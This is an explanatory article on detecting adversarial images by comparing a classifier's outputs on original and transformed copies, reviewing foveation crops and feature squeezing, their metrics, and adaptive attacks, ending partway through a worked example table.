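# Detecting adversarial images by transforming them: foveation, smoothing, scaling and denoising compared

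## How a second look at an image can reveal tampering

Transformation-based detection methods identify images that someone has altered to mislead a neural network. The detector runs the network on the image as received and on a cropped, blurred, rescaled or denoised copy, then compares the two outputs. The outputs tend to be similar for an ordinary photograph but often differ for an image altered to fool the network, because the alteration relies on fine pixel detail that even a mild transformation can disturb. The main proposals date from 2015 to 2018. Versions built on diffusion models, the networks behind many image generators, came later.

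### Classifiers and the images that fool them

An image classifier assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of classes. Its last layer produces a raw score for each class, the logit, and the softmax function converts the logits l into positive numbers that add up to 1:

softmax(l)_i = exp(l_i) / Σ_j exp(l_j)

Researchers usually treat these numbers as probabilities, and the class with the largest one is the prediction. The full list holds more information than the prediction alone. For example, if the entry for "panda" falls from 0.95 to 0.51, the label stays the same even though the output has changed a lot.

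An adversarial example is an input altered, usually slightly, so that a model gives a wrong output although a person would still see the image correctly. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) reproduces the best-known case, a photograph that a standard network correctly classified as a panda. After Goodfellow and colleagues added a faint pattern to it, the network classified it as a gibbon with high confidence.

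The attacker starts from a correctly classified image x and looks for an image x′ with a different label, subject to ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε. The difference x′ − x is the perturbation, and the perturbation budget ε is the largest size an evaluation allows for it. An untargeted attacker accepts any wrong label, while a targeted attacker wants a particular one. Xu, Evans and Qi (2017) explain in *Feature Squeezing* that the budget stands in for human perception, which is hard to model or test.

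Three norms measure the perturbation. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any pixel, the L2 norm is the Euclidean size of all the changes, and the L0 norm is the number of pixels changed, regardless of how much each one changes. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, one L∞ attack that Xu and colleagues ran changed 98% of the pixels, but none by more than 0.004 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is about one brightness step out of 255. An L0 attack on the same network changed 0.3% of the pixels, by as much as 0.898. A transformation that removes large changes to scattered pixels may do little against small changes across the whole image, so a detection result is hard to interpret without knowing the norm of the attack.

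The same few attacks recur in the experiments. All of them use the gradient, which gives how fast and in which direction the network's output changes as each pixel changes.

L-BFGS, named after a numerical optimisation algorithm, searches for the smallest perturbation that produces a wrong label. *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models* (Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and colleagues, 2021) lists it as the earliest of these attacks. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single step, shifting every pixel up or down by the same amount, whichever raises the network's error. The basic iterative method (BIM) repeats that step in smaller increments and keeps the total change within a set limit. Projected gradient descent (PGD) does the same from a random starting point. DeepFool approximates the classifier by a linear one near the current image, moves the image towards the nearest boundary between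 classes, and repeats until the label changes.

The Jacobian-based saliency map approach (JSMA) finds the few pixels with the most influence on a chosen target class and changes them heavily. The Carlini-Wagner attacks, one for each norm, are optimisation searches like L-BFGS, but they work on the logits and usually find smaller perturbations. Raising their confidence setting makes the misclassification stronger but often requires a larger perturbation. They are much slower than FGSM, which took Xu and colleagues 0.02 seconds per ImageNet image, compared with 20 to 29 seconds for the L2 version of Carlini-Wagner and 10 to 16 minutes for the L0 version.

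### The generic detector

Let f(x) be the softmax output of the network on image x. The defender chooses a transformation T, computes f(x) and f(T(x)), and measures the distance between them, the prediction inconsistency:

d(x) = ‖f(x) − f(T(x))‖₁

The detector flags the image if d(x) exceeds a threshold t. The L1 distance used here is the sum of the absolute differences between the two lists of probabilities. It ranges from 0, when the outputs are identical, to 2, when the network assigns probability 1 to a different class each time.

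Suppose a classifier gives an attacked panda picture 0.90 for "gibbon", 0.05 for "panda" and 0.05 for everything else, and gives a blurred copy 0.10, 0.85 and 0.05. Adding the absolute changes gives a distance of 0.80 + 0.80 + 0 = 1.60. Blurring an untouched panda picture might lower its "panda" score from 0.95 to 0.91, with the missing 0.04 spread over other classes, for a distance of 0.08. Any threshold between 0.08 and 1.60 separates the attacked picture from the untouched one.

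The parts of this scheme can be swapped for others. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2020), in *Beating Attackers At Their Own Games*, write it so that f can be the output of any layer and the distances from several transformations are combined. Xu and colleagues combine their distances by taking the largest. Meng and Chen (2017), in *MagNet*, replace the L1 distance with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, another measure of the difference between two probability distributions.

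Comparing f(x) with f(T(x)) avoids the need to train a second network to tell adversarial images from legitimate ones, which is the main alternative. Such a network needs many adversarial examples, and it may learn features specific to the attacks that produced them. Meng and Chen describe an earlier detector of this kind that raised false alarms on many normal images when trained on faint perturbations, and missed faint perturbations when trained on strong ones.

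For the comparison to work, Xu and colleagues require T to reverse the effect of the perturbation on adversarial images while leaving the classifier's predictions on legitimate images nearly unchanged. Either condition is trivial to meet alone. A transformation that does nothing preserves every legitimate prediction but also every attack, and one that paints the whole image grey removes any perturbation along with the image's content. Useful transformations lie somewhere between these extremes, and more smoothing or coarser colours will generally reverse more attacks but also change more legitimate predictions.

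The detector can raise an alarm even if the transformation doesn't restore the correct label. If the network labels an attacked picture of a panda "gibbon" and its blurred copy "teddy bear", the outputs disagree and the detector fires. It misses the attack when the network still labels the blurred copy "gibbon" with much the same confidence. The absence of an alarm also doesn't mean that the label is right, because the network may misread an untampered photograph in the same way both times.

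### Recovering the label and raising the alarm

A defender can use the transformation T to recover the right label or to detect the attack and refuse the image, and the literature does not always distinguish these goals. Recovering the label, called purification, means classifying T(x) and using that answer instead of f(x). It need not involve comparing the two outputs or flagging the image. A system can also try to do both by rejecting suspicious images and cleaning the rest.

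Whether to purify an image or raise an alarm depends on how the system or its operator can respond. Purification keeps a system running, but nobody learns that an attack took place. An alarm is useful where there is a safe fallback. Xu and colleagues give the example of an autonomous drone that returns to base. They also point to online services, where an operator who notices even failed attempts can identify the client probing the system.

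*Foveation-Based Mechanisms Alleviate Adversarial Examples* (Luo, Boix and colleagues, 2015) measures recovery, reporting how often a cropped image regains its correct label. Meng and Chen count a decision on an adversarial image as correct if the defence either flags the image or labels it correctly. If a defence of this second kind receives 100 adversarial images, flags 60, cleans the other 40 and labels 30 of those correctly, its detection rate is 60%, but its score on Meng and Chen's definition is 90%. Both figures are legitimate, but it would be a mistake to rank defences by comparing one figure with the other.

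When a crop corrects the label of an adversarial image, the model's outputs before and after the crop must differ. High recovered accuracy therefore suggests that comparing the two outputs could help detect adversarial images. It doesn't establish the false positive rate, which depends on how much the same crop changes the outputs for legitimate images.

### Thresholds, error rates and ROC-AUC

The defender can set the threshold without any adversarial images. Xu and colleagues compute d(x) for a set of legitimate images and choose a threshold that no more than 5% of them exceed. Meng and Chen also set their threshold using normal images, which they hold back from training.

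Setting the threshold on legitimate images approximately fixes the false positive rate, the share of legitimate images that the detector flags. On ImageNet, Xu and colleagues set the threshold to flag 5% of legitimate images, but it flagged 8.33% of new ones. The detection rate, the share of adversarial examples that the detector flags, then depends on the attack. Even if the threshold is set without using attacks, the transformations were not chosen that way. Xu and colleagues tried several combinations and kept the one that did best against the attacks in their test. An operator can't do this for an unfamiliar attack, so the best detection rates in their paper are probably somewhat higher than the operator would get.

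Their detection rate also covers only successful adversarial examples, meaning those that fool the undefended network. Failed attempts are harder for this method to detect because they change the network's output less. On ImageNet, the detector flagged 85.94% of the successful examples and 25% of the failed ones. Leaving the failures out of the main figure is reasonable because they do no harm, but a paper that pools the two groups will report a lower rate for the same detector.

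A third measure, the ROC-AUC, does not depend on any one threshold. Lowering t raises both the detection rate and the false positive rate, and plotting one against the other gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The area under that curve (AUC) equals the probability that a random adversarial example scores higher than a random legitimate image, so 50% is chance and 100% is perfect separation. Because the area covers every threshold, including many with more false alarms than any operator would tolerate, it can overstate how well the detector works in use. The ImageNet detector just described has a ROC-AUC of 94.24%, but at its working threshold it still missed about one successful attack in seven. Where attacks are rare, even a low false positive rate can mean that most alarms are false.

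### Attackers who do not know the defence, and attackers who do

In a static attack, the attacker does not know about the defence, but often has full knowledge of the classifier. In an adaptive attack, the attacker knows the defence and designs the attack around it. Meng and Chen call the static case "blackbox", but Wiyatno and colleagues use that term for an attacker who sees only the classifier's outputs. Aldahdooh and colleagues avoid this ambiguity by describing the attacker's knowledge of the classifier separately from knowledge of the detector, which can be zero, limited or perfect.

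A high detection rate against static attacks does not carry over to adaptive ones, because the two attackers search for different images. A static attacker stops searching once f(x′) is wrong and the perturbation is small. The search ignores the transformation T, so whether f(T(x′)) agrees with f(x′) is left to chance, and the detection rate measures how often they disagree enough to be detected. An adaptive attacker looks for an image that fools the network and also keeps the disagreement score d(x′) below the threshold t. A static test provides almost no information about how many such images exist within the perturbation budget, or how hard they are to find.

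Meng and Chen argue that a defended classifier still has adversarial examples unless it agrees with human judgement on nearly every possible image. A classifier and its defence together form another classifier, and an attacker who knows all of its parameters can attack it with the same methods as before. Meng and Chen tested this on their own system by aiming the Carlini-Wagner attack at the component that cleans images, and every resulting example fooled it.

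Results from adaptive attacks can mislead too. Xu and colleagues objected that an adaptive attack on an early version of their detector could alter pixels without limit, and that many of the resulting pictures would look suspicious or unrecognisable to a person. The success rate of such an attack is little evidence of how the detector handles small perturbations from an attacker unaware of the defence. A failed adaptive attack is also weak evidence that a defence works, since a better search may succeed. Wiyatno and colleagues recount that several defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference, were broken shortly after the acceptance decisions. Those defences had made the gradients hard to use without removing the underlying weakness.

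### What the four founding papers measured

The four papers that introduced the main transformations are often cited together, but their headline figures measure different things. Luo and colleagues measured top-5 accuracy, which counts an answer as correct if the right class is among the network's five highest scores, and did not build a detector. Xiao, Deng and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Adversarial Examples Based on Spatial Consistency Information for Semantic Segmentation*, studied segmentation, which assigns a class to every pixel, rather than classification. Their detectors therefore compare whole maps of a street scene, and they used rescaling as a baseline for a different method of their own.

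| Work | Transformation | Images | Main measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues | Cropping to a region | ImageNet | Top-5 accuracy after the crop |
| Meng and Chen | Trained autoencoder | MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (tiny photographs in ten classes) | Adversarial images either flagged or correctly labelled |
| Xu and colleagues | Fewer colours, smoothing | MNIST, CIFAR-10, ImageNet | Detection rate, false positive rate, ROC-AUC |
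| Xiao and colleagues | Scaling by Gaussian blur | Cityscapes and BDD100K (street scenes) | ROC-AUC for segmentation |

None of the four papers reports experiments on faces. Xu and colleagues come closest, suggesting as future work that rebuilding a face from a small set of standard components, an old technique in face recognition, might remove a perturbation.

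## Foveation: running the network on part of the image

Luo and colleagues proposed the simplest of the transformations, which is to crop the image, resize the crop to fill the network's input, and classify it. They call this a foveation, after the fovea, the small central part of the retina that gives sharp vision. An object in the crop reaches the network at a new position and scale. Networks trained on ImageNet still recognize objects well after such changes because their training photographs show objects in many places and sizes. The argument for foveation is that these changes disrupt an adversarial perturbation much more than they disrupt recognition of the object.

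### Why a crop might undo a perturbation

The argument builds on an explanation of adversarial examples by Goodfellow and colleagues, who proposed that a network behaves much like a linear classifier. A linear classifier multiplies each pixel value by a fixed weight and adds up the products. Let s(x) be the logit for the correct class, w the list of weights and δ the perturbation. Then

s(x + δ) = w·x + w·δ

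The second term can be large even if every entry of δ is tiny, because δ has so many entries. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values. If every weight had size 0.01 and the attacker moved every value by 0.004 in the harmful direction, the score would fall by about 6.

Luo and colleagues tested this explanation on AlexNet, GoogLeNet and VGG, three leading ImageNet networks of the time, and found that it holds only in part. The score change from feeding a network the perturbation alone was unrelated to the change from adding the perturbation to the photograph. If the network were linear everywhere, the two would be equal. Close to the original photograph, however, the score changed roughly linearly as the perturbation grew.

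Keeping only the part of the perturbation inside the object's bounding box lowered accuracy almost as much as the whole perturbation did. Accuracy was about 40 percentage points higher when only the background part remained.

Their first hypothesis, based on these results, is that a network responds linearly to small changes in regions that contain an object it recognises, and may respond non-linearly elsewhere. They attribute this to the network's rectified linear units, which pass positive inputs unchanged and output zero otherwise, so the network is linear as long as the same units stay active.

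The second hypothesis is that a network's tolerance of shifts and rescaling covers objects but not perturbations, which look nothing like the objects in the training photographs. Let T be the crop. Cropping and linear resizing are both linear operations, so T(x + δ) = T(x) + T(δ). If the network still recognises the object, the first hypothesis applies to the crop as well, and

s(T(x + δ)) ≈ w·T(x) + w·T(δ)

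The first term is the score of the cropped clean image, which should stay about as high as before. The second term should shrink, because the attack matched δ to the weights pixel by pixel, and the crop shifts and stretches δ out of alignment with them.

The following scores are invented to show how this can restore the right class.

| | Panda | Gibbon |
|---|---|---|
| Clean photograph, whole | 12 | 7 |
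| Effect of the perturbation | −4 | +4 |
| **Attacked photograph, whole** | **8** | **11** |
| Clean photograph, cropped | 11.5 | 7 |
| Effect of the perturbation after the crop | −1 | +1 |
| **Attacked photograph, cropped** | **10.5** | **8** |

Cropping lowers the panda score by half a point but removes three quarters of the perturbation's effect, so "panda" again has the highest score. If these were the only two classes, softmax would give "panda" a probability of 0.05 on the whole attacked image and 0.92 on the crop, a prediction inconsistency of about 1.75. The inconsistency for the clean photograph would be about 0.01.

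Luo and colleagues checked the second hypothesis by measuring the two terms separately. Across correctly classified images, the crop changed the perturbation's contribution to the score more than it changed the clean image's score, as the hypothesis predicts.

The derivation assumes without justification that the same weights w apply before and after the crop. The network is only locally linear, and a cropped image can be far from the original in pixel terms, so the weights that describe the network near T(x) may be quite different. This doesn't weaken the defence against an attacker who fitted δ to the whole image, since δ is then unlikely to match the new weights. But the argument doesn't rule out an attack that fits δ to the weights near the crop, or to both sets at once.

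### The crops and their results

The experiments used several kinds of crop:

- The object crop follows the bounding box that a human annotator drew around the target object. If an image has several boxes, the scores are averaged.
- The saliency crops are three regions centred on the most eye-catching parts of the image, as predicted by a separate model of human attention. Their scores are averaged too.
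- The ten standard crops are the four corners and the centre, plus a mirror image of each. Each crop drops about 21% of the image. A variant uses three of the ten, chosen at random.
- The shifted crops start from an attack on the object crop itself. They move the frame slightly, cutting off part of the object and letting in some background. One version averages ten shifts and another uses a single random one.

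The next table gives top-5 accuracy in per cent. The minimum perturbation is the smallest that L-BFGS found for each image. The larger perturbation changes pixels by an average of 5.3 in every image, apparently on a scale of 0 to 255.

| Image given to the network | AlexNet | GoogLeNet | VGG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, whole | 78.4 | 87.4 | 85.4 |
| Clean, object crop | 81.9 | 89.4 | 91.2 |
| Minimum perturbation, whole | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
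| Minimum perturbation, object crop | 78.0 | 83.1 | 82.6 |
| Minimum perturbation, saliency crops | 70.8 | 78.8 | 81.6 |
| Larger perturbation, whole | 11.7 | 16.2 | 14.8 |
| Larger perturbation, object crop | 54.0 | 59.7 | 51.8 |
| Larger perturbation, saliency crops | 49.9 | 58.7 | 52.3 |

The minimum perturbation lowers AlexNet's accuracy from 78.4% to 0.5%, and the object crop raises it back to 78.0%. This result is the basis for the claim that a foveation almost restores the original accuracy. The comparison slightly overstates the recovery, because cropping to the object also improves accuracy on clean images. Compared with clean crops, accuracy on perturbed crops is still 3.9 points lower for AlexNet and 8.6 points lower for VGG. The recovery was also weaker against the fast gradient sign method, where the object crop brought VGG back to only 68.6%.

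The experiments of Luo and colleagues suggest that the crop does more than remove distracting background. On clean images, removing clutter or averaging several crops added only about 5 points of accuracy. When they attacked images already cropped to the object, with almost no background left to remove, one random shift still brought AlexNet's accuracy from 1.8% back to 76.8%. *Retina gap junctions support the robust perception by warping neural representational geometries* (2026), which proposes a different defence modelled on the retina, instead describes the foveal mechanism roughly as removing the background and leaving only the object.

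A more serious problem is the choice of the minimum perturbation. It is barely strong enough to push the right class out of the top five, so a transformation that weakens it even slightly will often bring the class back. The larger perturbation is a fairer test, and it is still small. Luo and colleagues judged that L-BFGS perturbations become slightly visible at an average of about 15 per pixel, nearly three times the size of this one. Under the larger perturbation, AlexNet's accuracy was 11.7% on the whole image and 54.0% on the object crop, compared with 81.9% on clean crops. The whole-image accuracy is higher than under the minimum perturbation because some images need a larger change before the network fails.

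They also measured how much larger a perturbation must be to fool the network after the crop. Their text gives a factor of about 5 for L-BFGS and 5 to 8 for the fast gradient sign method, but the table in their appendix gives 8.4 to 25.9 for L-BFGS and 3.0 to 6.3 for the fast gradient sign method. On either set of figures, the crop makes the original attack much less efficient. But they seem to have obtained these factors by scaling up the existing perturbation, and an attacker could instead look for a new one that takes the crop into account.

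The best crop isn't available in practice either, since it relies on a human annotation of the object the network is supposed to identify. Saliency crops are the realistic version, and on AlexNet they recovered 7 points less. Luo and colleagues noticed that the perturbations barely affected the saliency maps, which they attributed to the attacks targeting the classifier rather than the saliency model. An attacker who knew about the defence could target both.

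The clean-image results give only a rough idea of how many false alarms a detector based on these crops would raise. The object crop raised VGG's top-5 accuracy on clean images by 5.9 points, so it must have brought the right class into the top five for at least 5.9% of them. Some of those changes in the network's output might be too small to trigger an alarm, while the output for other clean images might change a lot without affecting top-5 accuracy.

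### Perturbations that survive many transformations

Luo and colleagues claim that foveation works even when the attacker takes a foveation into account. Their evidence is the shifted-crop experiment, in which they computed a perturbation for the object crop that reduced accuracy on that crop to between 1.8% and 3.1%. When they classified a different view, either a shifted crop or the whole photograph with the attacked object pasted back in, accuracy returned to between 75% and 84%.

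Here the attacker knows a different crop from the one the defender uses. According to the paper, a defender facing a better-informed attacker can always switch to a new foveation. That only works if no single perturbation fools the network across all the foveations the defender might choose.

Such perturbations exist for a broad range of transformations. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, cite the foveation paper as evidence that ordinary adversarial examples are fragile, and then show that they are fragile because earlier attacks optimised them for one fixed view. Their method, Expectation Over Transformation, instead looks for a perturbation that works on average over a chosen set of random transformations.

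They tested it on 1,000 ImageNet images, each with a randomly chosen wrong class as the target. The transformations combined rescaling by a factor of 0.9 to 1.4, rotation by up to 22.5 degrees, shifts, changes in brightness and random noise. Across 1,000 random transformations of each image, the network's output was the attacker's class 96.4% of the time on average and the correct class 0.9% of the time. Under the same transformations, it classified the original images correctly 70.0% of the time.

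The effect also occurred with three-dimensional objects. Across 200 combinations of a computer-generated object and a target class, the network assigned the target label in an average of 83.4% of random views. Athalye and colleagues also 3D-printed a turtle with an altered surface pattern and photographed it from 100 viewpoints. The network labelled it "rifle" in 82 photographs and "turtle" in two. The attack was less reliable with a printed baseball, which received the target label "espresso" in 59 photographs and the correct label in ten.

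None of this tests the 2015 crops directly. A tight crop around a small object can magnify it by far more than 1.4 times, and Athalye and colleagues give no guarantee outside the range of transformations they chose. But the second hypothesis relies on these same changes, shifting and rescaling. Its claim that a network's tolerance doesn't extend to perturbations seems to describe only the perturbations that 2015 attacks produced.

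Switching to a foveation the attacker doesn't expect may not help much either. *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (2018) reports that perturbations built to withstand random noise were also much more likely to survive other image transformations, even though the attack wasn't designed for those transformations.

Athalye and colleagues found that an attack generally needs a larger perturbation to work across a wider range of transformations, and that it fails if the perturbation size is limited tightly enough. A varied set of crops could therefore help the defender by forcing an attacker to make more visible changes. Measuring how much more visible would require attacking the full set of crops at once, which the foveation paper did not do.

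### Building foveation into the network

Luo and colleagues suggested that a network might be more robust if it combined several glances at an image, as people do. Later researchers pursued this idea, mostly by training networks on foveated images instead of cropping the input to an already trained one. These models combine their views into one answer and don't flag the image when the views disagree, so the results below are accuracies under attack, not detection rates.

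*Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) resampled images so that detail was densest around a fixation point. Under an L2 Carlini-Wagner attack on a small subset of ImageNet, a network with this resampling kept 81% accuracy, compared with 69.2% for a standard network. The researchers checked their attacks by confirming that many-step attacks did at least as well as single-step ones. When an iterative attack does worse than a single step, the usual reason is gradient masking, in which the gradient no longer points towards the adversarial examples even though they still exist.

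The advantage nearly disappeared in a later comparison. In *Training on Foveated Images Improves Robustness to Adversarial Attacks*, Shah and Raj (2023) trained their own version of the resampling model and attacked it with Auto-PGD, a form of PGD that adjusts its step size automatically. The model kept 2.2% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 0.1% for an ordinary network.

The R-Blur method imitates the loss of detail and colour towards the edge of human vision. It adds noise to the image, then blurs it and reduces its colour more the further a pixel lies from the fixation point. The fixation point is random during training. At test time, a model of human gaze picks five fixation points in turn, and the network processes the image once for each.

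| Method (ImageNet) | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under Auto-PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 70.3% | 0.1% |
| Resampling around a fixation | 67.7% | 2.2% |
| R-Blur | 60.5% | 17.2% |
| Adversarial training | 61.3% | 43.5% |

R-Blur lowers accuracy on clean images by about 10 points. Adversarial training, in which the network learns from adversarial examples, lowers it by roughly as much but gives much more protection against attacks. R-Blur did better than adversarial training on ordinary image damage such as fog or compression. The attacks tested were small, with a maximum L∞ budget of 0.008, about two brightness steps out of 255.

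Foveation accounts for only part of the gain. When Shah and Raj removed the components one at a time, the noise added in training mattered most, followed by the distance-dependent blur and then the use of several fixation points. Blurring the whole image evenly helped very little. There is some evidence that the remaining robustness is real, because a statistical method that certifies a prediction as stable within a given L2 distance gave accuracies close to those measured under attack.

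*On Inherent Adversarial Robustness of Active Vision Systems* (2024) reports that two existing models that classify an image from several low-resolution glimpses were two to three times as robust as a standard network. The test was black-box, meaning the attacker could not use the model's internals, so it is weak evidence that these models would resist an attacker who can optimise against all the glimpses together.

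*Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024) describes a network that receives several copies of each image at once, at 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels across, each enlarged back to full size. Random noise, small shifts, and changes in contrast and colour imitate the constant tiny movements of the eye. A rule called CrossMax combines predictions from several layers of the network and limits the influence of any one overconfident layer. The method includes earlier layers because when an attack makes the network classify a dog as a car, the features in those layers often still look mostly like a dog's.

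Fort and Lakshminarayanan reported about 72% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, without adversarial training. They tested against AutoAttack, a standard suite of strong attacks, with an L∞ budget of 8/255, four times the largest used to test R-Blur. The CIFAR-10 accuracy was comparable with that of the best three defences reported at the time.

Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, retrained the system from the released code and found that most of this robustness was gradient masking. Its accuracy under AutoAttack was 61.8% on CIFAR-10 and 47.9% on CIFAR-100. The CIFAR-10 result was somewhat below the published figure, which came from larger models and longer training. Attacks adapted to the defence reduced accuracy to 10.9% and 13.6%, on 100 test images from each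 collection. The random preprocessing and the CrossMax rule had made the network's error vary so irregularly with small changes to the image that gradient searches got stuck. Attacks that accounted for both found adversarial examples that AutoAttack had missed.

A separate check supported the same conclusion. Zhang and colleagues rebuilt the last layer to guarantee that every image had an adversarial example nearby, and the original evaluation's attack found it only 60% of the time. Fort discovered a bug in the first version of their report that had allowed perturbations up to ten times the permitted size. The figures above are the corrected ones.

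The episode also counts against a common argument for defences modelled on human vision. Fort and Lakshminarayanan had proposed that a model is robust if attacks on it produce changes a person can interpret, such as cat-like features when the target is "cat". Zhang and colleagues agreed that many of the changes were interpretable, but the model was still easy to fool.

Some of the 2026 work on foveated models is about gaze rather than attacks. In *FoAViS*, Hassler, Henrich and colleagues (2026) train a model to choose its own fixation points so they can study the viewing strategies it develops. *Why We Look Where We Look* (2026) finds that a model's fixations resemble human ones less when its foveation is much weaker or stronger than a person's.

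*Foveation-Guided Dynamic Token Selection for Robust and Efficient Vision Transformers* (Akkaya, Jeeveswaran and colleagues, 2026) tests a modified vision transformer against adversarial attacks. A vision transformer divides an image into patches and processes each as a unit called a token. The modified version combines information at several scales, then passes only the tokens it selects through each layer's main computation. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, a model set to select about half the tokens averaged 33.3% accuracy under attack, compared with 26.3% for DeiT, a standard transformer. The 27% improvement the paper presents is relative, and the absolute gain is 7 percentage points.

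Foveation gives little protection against the most effective attacks. This is hard to see from the average, which covers twelve attacks and one test with plain random noise on which both models scored above 74%. A real attacker would use whichever attack worked best. At a budget of 8/255, that was the iterative fast gradient sign method with momentum, which left the foveated model with 3.1% accuracy and DeiT with 0.9%.

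The results look better for the version that selects the fewest tokens, but the attacks on it seem to have been too weak. Ten-step Auto-PGD left that model with 46.7% accuracy, while a single-step attack with the same budget left it with 32.0%. The 2020 study checked for this reversal. The smallest ordinary DeiT also shows it, at 16.8% and 6.6%, so the cause may be weak attack runs rather than the foveated design. Either way, 46.7% overstates the model's robustness, because the simpler attack lowered its accuracy further.

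## Feature squeezing: fewer colours and smoother pixels

Unlike cropping, feature squeezing keeps the whole picture. It removes fine detail by either reducing the number of colours or making nearby pixels more alike. Xu and colleagues released the method in 2017 and presented it in 2018 at NDSS, a computer security conference. Their paper includes a test of a working detector, unlike the foveation paper.

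Digital images hold far more detail than a classifier needs. A pixel in a standard colour image can take about 16 million values, yet people easily recognise most pictures in black and white. An attacker can hide a perturbation in the extra detail. Feature squeezing turns many slightly different images into the same one, which leaves the attacker fewer ways to alter the picture.

### Reducing the number of colours

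A standard image stores each colour channel in 8 bits, which gives 256 levels of brightness. Reducing the bit depth to i bits leaves 2^i levels. For a pixel value v between 0 and 1, the squeezer multiplies by 2^i − 1, rounds to a whole number and divides back:

squeeze(v) = round(v × (2^i − 1)) / (2^i − 1)

With 4 bits the multiplier is 15, so the permitted values lie 1/15, or about 0.067, apart.

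| Pixel value | Multiplied by 15 | Rounded | After squeezing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 6.00 | 6 | 0.400 |
| 0.42 | 6.30 | 6 | 0.400 |
| 0.43 | 6.45 | 6 | 0.400 |
| 0.44 | 6.60 | 7 | 0.467 |

An attacker who raises a pixel from 0.40 to 0.42 gains nothing, because the squeezer rounds both values to 0.40. But raising it from 0.43 to 0.44 crosses a rounding boundary, so the squeezer increases the change from 0.01 to 0.067.

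If a photograph's pixel values are spread evenly between the permitted levels, the two effects cancel out on average. For example, BIM changed CIFAR-10 pixels by at most 0.008. At 4 bits, a shift of that size pushes about 12% of pixels across a rounding boundary. Those pixels change by 0.067 and the rest don't change, so the average change is still 0.008. Rounding therefore concentrates the perturbation in a scattered minority of pixels without shrinking it overall, and it moves every pixel in the image by up to 0.033. This disturbance probably reverses many attacks, since a perturbation only just strong enough to change the label may not survive it.

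Rounding works better on handwritten digits because most of their pixels are close to pure black or white. The 1-bit filter turns pixels below 0.5 black and all others white. It therefore erases a change of 0.30 to any pixel that started below 0.20 or at 0.80 and above. On MNIST, the filter raised accuracy on L∞ Carlini-Wagner examples from 0% to 100%, while accuracy on clean digits fell only from 99.43% to 99.33%.

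Classifying only the squeezed image would be unsafe. An image made of two nearly identical greys, one on each side of 0.5, looks blank to a person, but the 1-bit filter turns it into a sharp black and white picture. Xu and colleagues give this as a reason not to use a squeezer alone. Their detector would easily catch the trick, because the network's outputs for the original and squeezed images differ.

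### Smoothing

The median filter slides a small window over the image and replaces each pixel with the median of the values in the window. Suppose a 3 × 3 window covers a nearly uniform patch in which an attacker has raised the middle pixel to 0.95. In order, the nine values might be

0.20, 0.20, 0.20, 0.21, **0.21**, 0.21, 0.22, 0.22, 0.95

The median is the fifth value, 0.21, which replaces the middle pixel and removes the outlier. The mean would be 0.29 and leave a visible trace. The attacker would have to raise at least five of the nine pixels to push the median above 0.22.

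The final detectors use a 2 × 2 window, which gives less protection than a larger one. Its four pixels have two middle values, and the software takes the larger, so the filter removes one bright outlier but not two. But a larger window destroys more of the picture. CIFAR-10 images are only 32 pixels across, and a 3 × 3 filter changed the network's output on clean images so much that a detector using it alone needed a threshold of 1.94, out of a maximum of 2, to keep false alarms near 5%. That detector's detection rate was 48.6%, compared with 83.6% for the 2 × 2 filter.

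For each small patch of the image, non-local means searches a larger surrounding area for similar patches and replaces the patch with a weighted average of them. If the noise in different patches is independent and averages zero, much of it cancels, while an edge that appears in all of them stays sharp. The main settings are search area size, patch size and filter strength, so "11-3-4" means an 11 × 11 search area, 3 × 3 patches and a strength of 4. Xu and colleagues did not use this filter on MNIST because handwritten digits contain few similar patches.

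### Which squeezer works against which attack

The next table gives the CIFAR-10 network's percentage accuracy after each squeezer. The two ends of each range are the results for two choices of target class.

| Squeezer | Clean images | Carlini-Wagner L∞ | Carlini-Wagner L2 | Carlini-Wagner L0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4-bit colour | 93.1 | 69–74 | 84 | 7–10 |
| 2 × 2 median | 89.3 | 84–86 | 83–87 | 85–88 |
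| Non-local means (11-3-4) | 91.2 | 80–84 | 84–88 | 11 |

Colour reduction does badly against the L0 attack because that attack changes a few pixels by a large amount. On CIFAR-10 the largest change averaged 0.65 to 0.71, about ten times the gap between 4-bit levels, so rounding barely changes the altered pixels' values. The median filter suits this attack because it removes isolated extreme pixels, known as salt-and-pepper noise. Non-local means also fails here, probably because a patch with one extreme pixel resembles few other patches, so the filter has little to average it with.

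The contrast is weaker on ImageNet, where 4-bit colour restored accuracy to 38% against one version of the L0 attack and 67% against the other, while the median filter restored it to 85% against both. Since rounding can't have removed the altered pixels, it must have worked by disturbing the rest of the image.

The median filter is the best all-round squeezer on colour images, but it also reduces accuracy on clean images the most. On CIFAR-10, it lowered clean accuracy by 5.6 points. Reducing colour to 5 bits lowered it by 0.3 points but corrected far fewer attacks.

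Because squeezing leaves the network unchanged, a defender can combine it with adversarial training. Xu and colleagues tried this on MNIST with a network trained on PGD examples with an L∞ budget of 0.3. Against attacks with a larger budget of 0.4, that network's accuracy was 14.84%. An ordinary network with the 1-bit filter reached 87.60%, and the adversarially trained network with the filter reached 94.21%. The attacks did not take the filter into account.

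### Combining the squeezers into one score

An operator doesn't know which attack to expect, so the detector runs several squeezers and keeps the largest disagreement:

score(x) = max over k of ‖f(x) − f(T_k(x))‖₁

This is the generic detector's L1 distance, computed for each squeezer T_k. On CIFAR-10 the threshold was 1.1402. The following invented example applies the CIFAR-10 detector's three squeezers to two pictures of a cat, one untouched and one that an attacker has altered so the network labels it "dog". It combines the other eight classes into one.

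| Version of the image | Cat | Dog | Other | L1 distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Untouched, as received** | 0.90 | 0.06 | 0.04 | |
| 5-bit colour | 0.88 | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
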